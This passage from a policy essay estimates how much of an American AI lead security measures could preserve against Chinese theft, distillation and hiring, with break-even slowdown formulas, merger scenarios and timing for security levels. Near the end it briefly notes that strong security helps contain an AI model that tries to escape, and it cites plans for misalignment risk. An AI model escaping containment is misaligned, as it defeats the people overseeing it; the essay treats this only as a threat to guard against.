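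Chinese companies also make their own discoveries. mtslive writes in *America First* that they pioneered several techniques that American labs now use, although Kimi K3 also borrows from American models. Releasing a product can be enough to start others on the same path, as happened with OpenAI's o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

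Hiring can move research knowledge to either country. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. Noahpinion warns that the American government could lose this advantage by pushing Chinese researchers out of the country. Strict clearances at a frontier project might have a similar effect, because some of the researchers it rejected would presumably take their knowledge home.

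| Route | What the rival gets | Effect of classified-grade security |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | The leader's current model | Prevents many thefts |
| Spying on insights | Methods for its next model | Prevents some, at a high cost to research |
| Distillation | Many of a released model's skills | None, unless the newest model stays off the market |
| Hiring | Know-how and experience | Travel and contact rules help a little; clearances may push people out |
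| Publications and released products | Ideas, and proof that something is possible | Slight, since leading companies already publish little |
| Independent discovery | New methods of its own | None |
| Smuggled or rented chips | More computing power | None |

Classified-grade security mainly blocks two of the seven routes. The other five seem to have been enough to keep China within a year of the United States. If Anthropic is right that action on chips and distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, that action would add more time than preventing theft probably could. Anthropic has an interest in both policies, but its account fits the evidence on computing power. If better methods cut computing needs each year to a third of the previous year's level, a company with a tenth as many chips should be about two years behind. Chinese companies are well under a year behind, so something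 has made up most of the difference.

### How much of the lead prevention can save

In late 2026, preventing theft could plausibly save a tenth to a half of the lead an American project would have if nobody stole anything. For an eight-month lead, that is about three weeks to four months.

The low end applies if spies seldom get the newest weights and mostly take ideas that Chinese companies would soon have discovered, inferred or obtained through distillation. The upper end allows for more than one theft of weights a year. It could be higher if spies stole every new model, but even SL5 isn't guaranteed to stop every theft, so prevention would save less than theft could take. The Soviet case falls in the upper part of the range, but AI rivals have more legal and illegal alternatives than the Soviets had, so about a quarter is more likely than a half.

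The measured lead of six to nine months already reflects whatever spies have taken. If theft has cut the lead by a quarter, stopping it completely would eventually lengthen the lead to between eight and twelve months.

These figures would be too low for a model that could do most AI research by itself. If its owner kept it off the market, copying the weights would be a rival's main way to benefit from it. A rival with enough chips could then erase more than half the lead with one theft.

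## When a slower, better-guarded project stays ahead

Stronger security lengthens a project's lead only if it saves more of the lead by preventing theft than it loses by slowing research. The largest slowdown worth accepting can be calculated from rough values for the lead, the chance of theft and the damage a theft would do. The calculations below are illustrations and use invented chances of theft.

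### The break-even slowdown

Suppose a project is *L* months ahead of a rival that keeps pace with it, and what matters is the lead *T* months from now, perhaps when AI can do most AI research. Without stronger security, the rival has a chance *p* of stealing the newest model at the end of that time, and a theft removes a share *f* of the lead. The project's expected lead is then:

*L × (1 − pf)*

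Stronger security lowers the chance of theft to *q* but slows research by a fraction *s*, which uses up *sT* months of the lead. The expected lead becomes:

*(L − sT) × (1 − qf)*

The guarded project has the larger expected lead when:

*s < (L/T) × [1 − (1 − pf)/(1 − qf)]*

An eight-month lead is within the range of current estimates. If security cuts the chance of theft over 24 months from 80 percent to 20 percent, and a theft removes 70 percent of the lead, an unguarded project can expect to keep 3.5 of its eight months. A guarded project that is 10 percent slower loses 2.4 months to the slowdown and, on average, 14 percent of the rest to theft, which leaves 4.8 months. At a slowdown of about 16 percent, the two projects have the same expected lead.

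| Share of the lead a theft removes | Break-even slowdown over 12 months | Over 24 months | Over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| 42% | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| 70% | 33% | 16% | 11% |

In the middle row, security saves about a quarter of the lead, the most likely figure given the evidence as of late 2026. Over two years, Aschenbrenner's 10 percent slowdown would then lose about as much of the lead as security saves. It would lose clearly less over one year and clearly more over three.

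The horizon matters so much because security slows the project every month, while only one theft occurs in this example. Even if nobody stole anything, a 10 percent slowdown would take 80 months to use up an eight-month lead, and a 30 percent slowdown would take about 27.

A security plan can pass this test and still be the wrong choice. Suppose moderate measures would cut the chance of theft to 40 percent and slow research by 5 percent, while strict ones would cut it to 20 percent and slow research by 15 percent. If a theft removes 70 percent of the lead, the strict plan leaves an expected lead of 3.8 months, which is slightly more than with no plan but less than the 4.9 months the moderate plan leaves. A project should therefore check whether each additional measure protects more of the lead from theft than it loses through delay.

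### When secrets leak all the time

Spies can steal a few methods every month, and each one speeds up the rival's research. Security that stops some of these thefts slows the rival as well as the leader. The lead stops shrinking once the rival loses as much speed as the leader does.

Suppose security slows an American project by 15 percent, and the lead starts at eight months.

| Speed the rival loses when leaks stop | Lead after 24 months, if no weights are stolen |
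|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 months |
| 15% | 8 months |
| 25% | 10.4 months |

The two calculations can be combined, as long as *f* counts only the damage from stolen weights. The project can then accept the break-even slowdown plus however much the rival slows. If security slowed the rival by 5 percent, the break-even slowdown would rise from 9 percent to 14 percent.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much of China's progress comes from stolen methods. Chinese companies have so many other ways to learn that 5 percent seems more plausible than 25. Security would also stop only some of the leaks. In *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, Dean (2025) thought a top intelligence service would likely have at least one spy or coerced employee among 200 heavily scrutinized staff at an American company. A rival that still had untried stolen methods would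 also not slow down immediately.

### One company, all companies or a merged project

If only one American company tightens security, it gains nothing in its race with the others to offset the slowdown. If it is three months ahead of the closest of them and slows by 10 percent, it loses that lead in 30 months.

The country also gains little when only one company slows its research to improve security. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and China has an 80 percent chance of stealing from each. The chance that it gets at least one model is 99 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 20 percent, that chance falls only to 97 percent. A rule that made all three do the same would cut it to 49 percent and leave their relative positions unchanged.

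The most drastic way to slow everyone equally is to merge the companies into one national project. The research organization Forethought examines this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought notes that a merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, with more money and government help to do it. It would also have more computing power than any one company, which might make up for the slowdown.

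| Who guards their models | Chance that China steals at least one | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None of three companies | 99% | |
| One of three | 97% | None in the race with American rivals |
| All three | 49% | 18% |
| Two merged projects | 36% | 20% |
| One merged project | 20% | 21% |

The table uses an eight-month lead, a 24-month horizon and thefts that remove 70 percent of the lead. It leaves out any gain from pooled computing power. Under these assumptions, merging would let the country accept only about three points more slowdown than a common rule would. The table also treats each theft attempt as independent. If one flaw in widely used software exposed all three companies at once, having three targets would add less risk.

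China might also try harder to steal from a merged project. A reader commenting on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* objected that a model of a given ability is equally worth stealing whoever builds it. The authors replied that a government decision to pool everything would convince China that the model was worth more effort to steal. Merging might also increase the number of employees a spy could approach. In the authors' example, three companies with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000. One author expected the government to be able to provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, to between two and five projects. If so, a common rule could provide most of the security benefit without a merger.

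The stronger argument for merging is that it would pool computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five largest American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI, the largest user. By Greenblatt's formula, that much more computing power makes research 1.76 times as fast, so a merged project could slow down by 43 percent and still match OpenAI's pace.

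But the chips would have to be in buildings that met the security rules. If only half were, the project would stay ahead only if security slowed it by less than about 22 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, so the government could look for more chips elsewhere. But the other chips already have users, and some are outside the United States.

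An estimate by Berg and Ho (2025) in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* implies a smaller gain. They calculate that merging would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. With spending at the level of the Apollo program, about $244 billion a year, the gain would be two years. They also warn that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time however many chips a project has.

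If computing power accounts for about half of AI progress, a year's growth in it is equivalent to about six months of lead. A 25 percent slowdown would erase that lead in two years. Greenblatt gets a larger gain from a formula in which the additional chips speed up research every month, whereas Berg and Ho estimate a single jump in the size of training runs. The true gain could easily lie between the two estimates.

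A merger could also slow research for reasons unrelated to security. Forethought mentions bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas, and John Wentworth, commenting on the paper, expected a massive slowdown. He cited nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the funding. Another reader thought fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty may have caused the centralization rather than resulted from it. A third pointed out that a project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, code and experiments. The best-run of several companies will probably make these decisions better than a single project with no competitors to compare it to.

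China could respond by merging its own companies. If that sped up Chinese research by the same proportion, pooling chips would give the American project no relative advantage, and security would still slow it down.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A co-author later commented that two projects were probably better than either one or six. On the figures above, two guarded projects could accept nearly as much slowdown as one, though China would be more likely to steal at least one model. The two projects could also check each other's mistakes.

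### When to tighten security

In the 24-month example, weights stolen in the first year would be obsolete before the 24 months were up, unless the thief had used them to speed up its own research. A project might therefore put off the most disruptive rules for its weights until a theft would do lasting damage. But it can't put off preparing for them as long. Dean forecast that going from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months even with top-priority government help, and Harris and Harris heard that level 4 alone would take at least 18.

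Suppose the full rules slow research by 20 percent, while preparing buildings, chips and staff vetting slows it by 2 percent. Preparation takes 12 months, and the other figures are the same as in the first example.

| Plan | Lead used up by security | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger security | None | 3.5 months |
| Full rules for all 24 months | 4.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Prepare now, full rules for the last 6 months | 1.4 months | 5.6 months |
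| Start preparing in month 18 and carry on unguarded | Little | 3.5 months at most |
| Start preparing in month 18, then stop research for 6 months to finish | At least 6 months | 1.7 months at most |

The second row is generous because it assumes that the buildings are ready on the first day. Even so, the full rules leave a smaller lead than not strengthening security, because their 20 percent slowdown is above the break-even point of 16 percent. The same rules work well when they apply only for the last six months.

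The staged plan depends on knowing when those six months begin. A company could set a threshold in advance, such as a model that does a given share of its AI research. IFP proposes thresholds for deciding when to restrict automated AI research, and argues that people who disagree about how far automation will go might still agree on what to do if it gets there. Likewise, people who doubt that AI will soon automate research can accept strict security rules that take effect only if it does. The SL5 Task Force's goal is for a prepared project to be able to switch on SL5 in three to six months, so even a project that meets this goal would have to reach the threshold at least that long before it finishes the dangerous model.

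In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and the company moves to level 4 only after the theft. This is the worst order, because the company has already lost much of its lead when the added security slows its research.

Delaying protection is riskier for insights than for weights, because a method stolen in month 6 may still be useful in month 24. Situational Awareness argues that insights need the strongest protection years before weights do. But guarding insights may slow research less over time. Dean expected about 2,000 employees of the leading American company to have access to its most important recent secrets in 2026. He thought the company could cut this to about 200 and then 100 as AI took over the research. Compartments would do less harm if most of the people they separated were no longer doing the research. A project could guard its few best methods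 closely now and extend the rules as its AI agents took over more of the work.

### Time for safety work

Many supporters of a long lead want to spend part of it on making AI safe. A month that goes to security is then no longer available for safety work, so a project needs to know how likely it is to have enough months left, as well as how many to expect on average. The first example, with a 10 percent slowdown, gives these possibilities:

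| | If nothing is stolen | If the newest model is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded project | 8 months (20% chance) | 2.4 months (80% chance) |
| Guarded project | 5.6 months (80% chance) | 1.7 months (20% chance) |

If safety work needs five months, the guarded project has an 80 percent chance of having enough time, compared with 20 percent for the unguarded one. If it needs seven months, the guarded project won't have enough time. At a 10 percent slowdown, the guarded project falls just short of the six extra months that Aschenbrenner had in mind for alignment research, but it would have them at about 8 percent.

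Opinions differ about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little use for such a delay in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time they provide. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months, the American government might secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation might allow ten years. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* warns that a company with a lead of one to 12 months can't ensure a high degree of safety. Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two.

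If Amodei or Lifland is right, no level of security would provide enough time by itself. Strong security could still make an international agreement easier to keep, since neither side would fear that the other would steal its models during a pause.

Slowing AI research would delay dangerous models, but this helps safety only if safety research slows less than the rest. If an air gap makes both 10 percent slower, researchers will have done no more safety work by the time each new model is ready. A deliberate pause, by contrast, would let safety researchers continue at full speed. One of the Forethought paper's authors, replying to Wentworth, said he didn't favor bureaucracy that slowed everything indiscriminately.

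A project may also refuse to pause when its lead would allow it. Forethought points out that a government that merged its AI companies to beat China could find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead than before.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that research moves at a steady pace. If AI speeds up its own development, slowing research today also delays the tools that would make later research faster, so a project that starts out 10 percent slower could end up more than 10 percent behind. A theft would also do more damage, because a month's lead would represent a larger difference in ability. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

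The slowdown may also change over time. Researchers get used to new rules and engineers automate the checks, but recruiting problems can get worse for years.

The formula measures only the lead over one rival. A theft by North Korea or a terrorist group might not shorten the lead over China, but it could give a dangerous model to people who would use it to attack others. Forethought thinks a merged project might do more to keep models from such groups than from China, which has far greater resources and more reason to keep trying. Strong security can also make sabotage harder and help contain a model that tries to escape. A government that cared about these dangers could reasonably accept a slowdown above the break-even figure.

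Comparing expected months can also obscure whether a project keeps a shorter lead or loses it entirely. Losing two months matters much more to a project that is one month ahead than to one that is eight months ahead. A project with a very short lead might prefer a small, certain slowdown to a large risk of theft, or it might find that even a small slowdown puts it behind.
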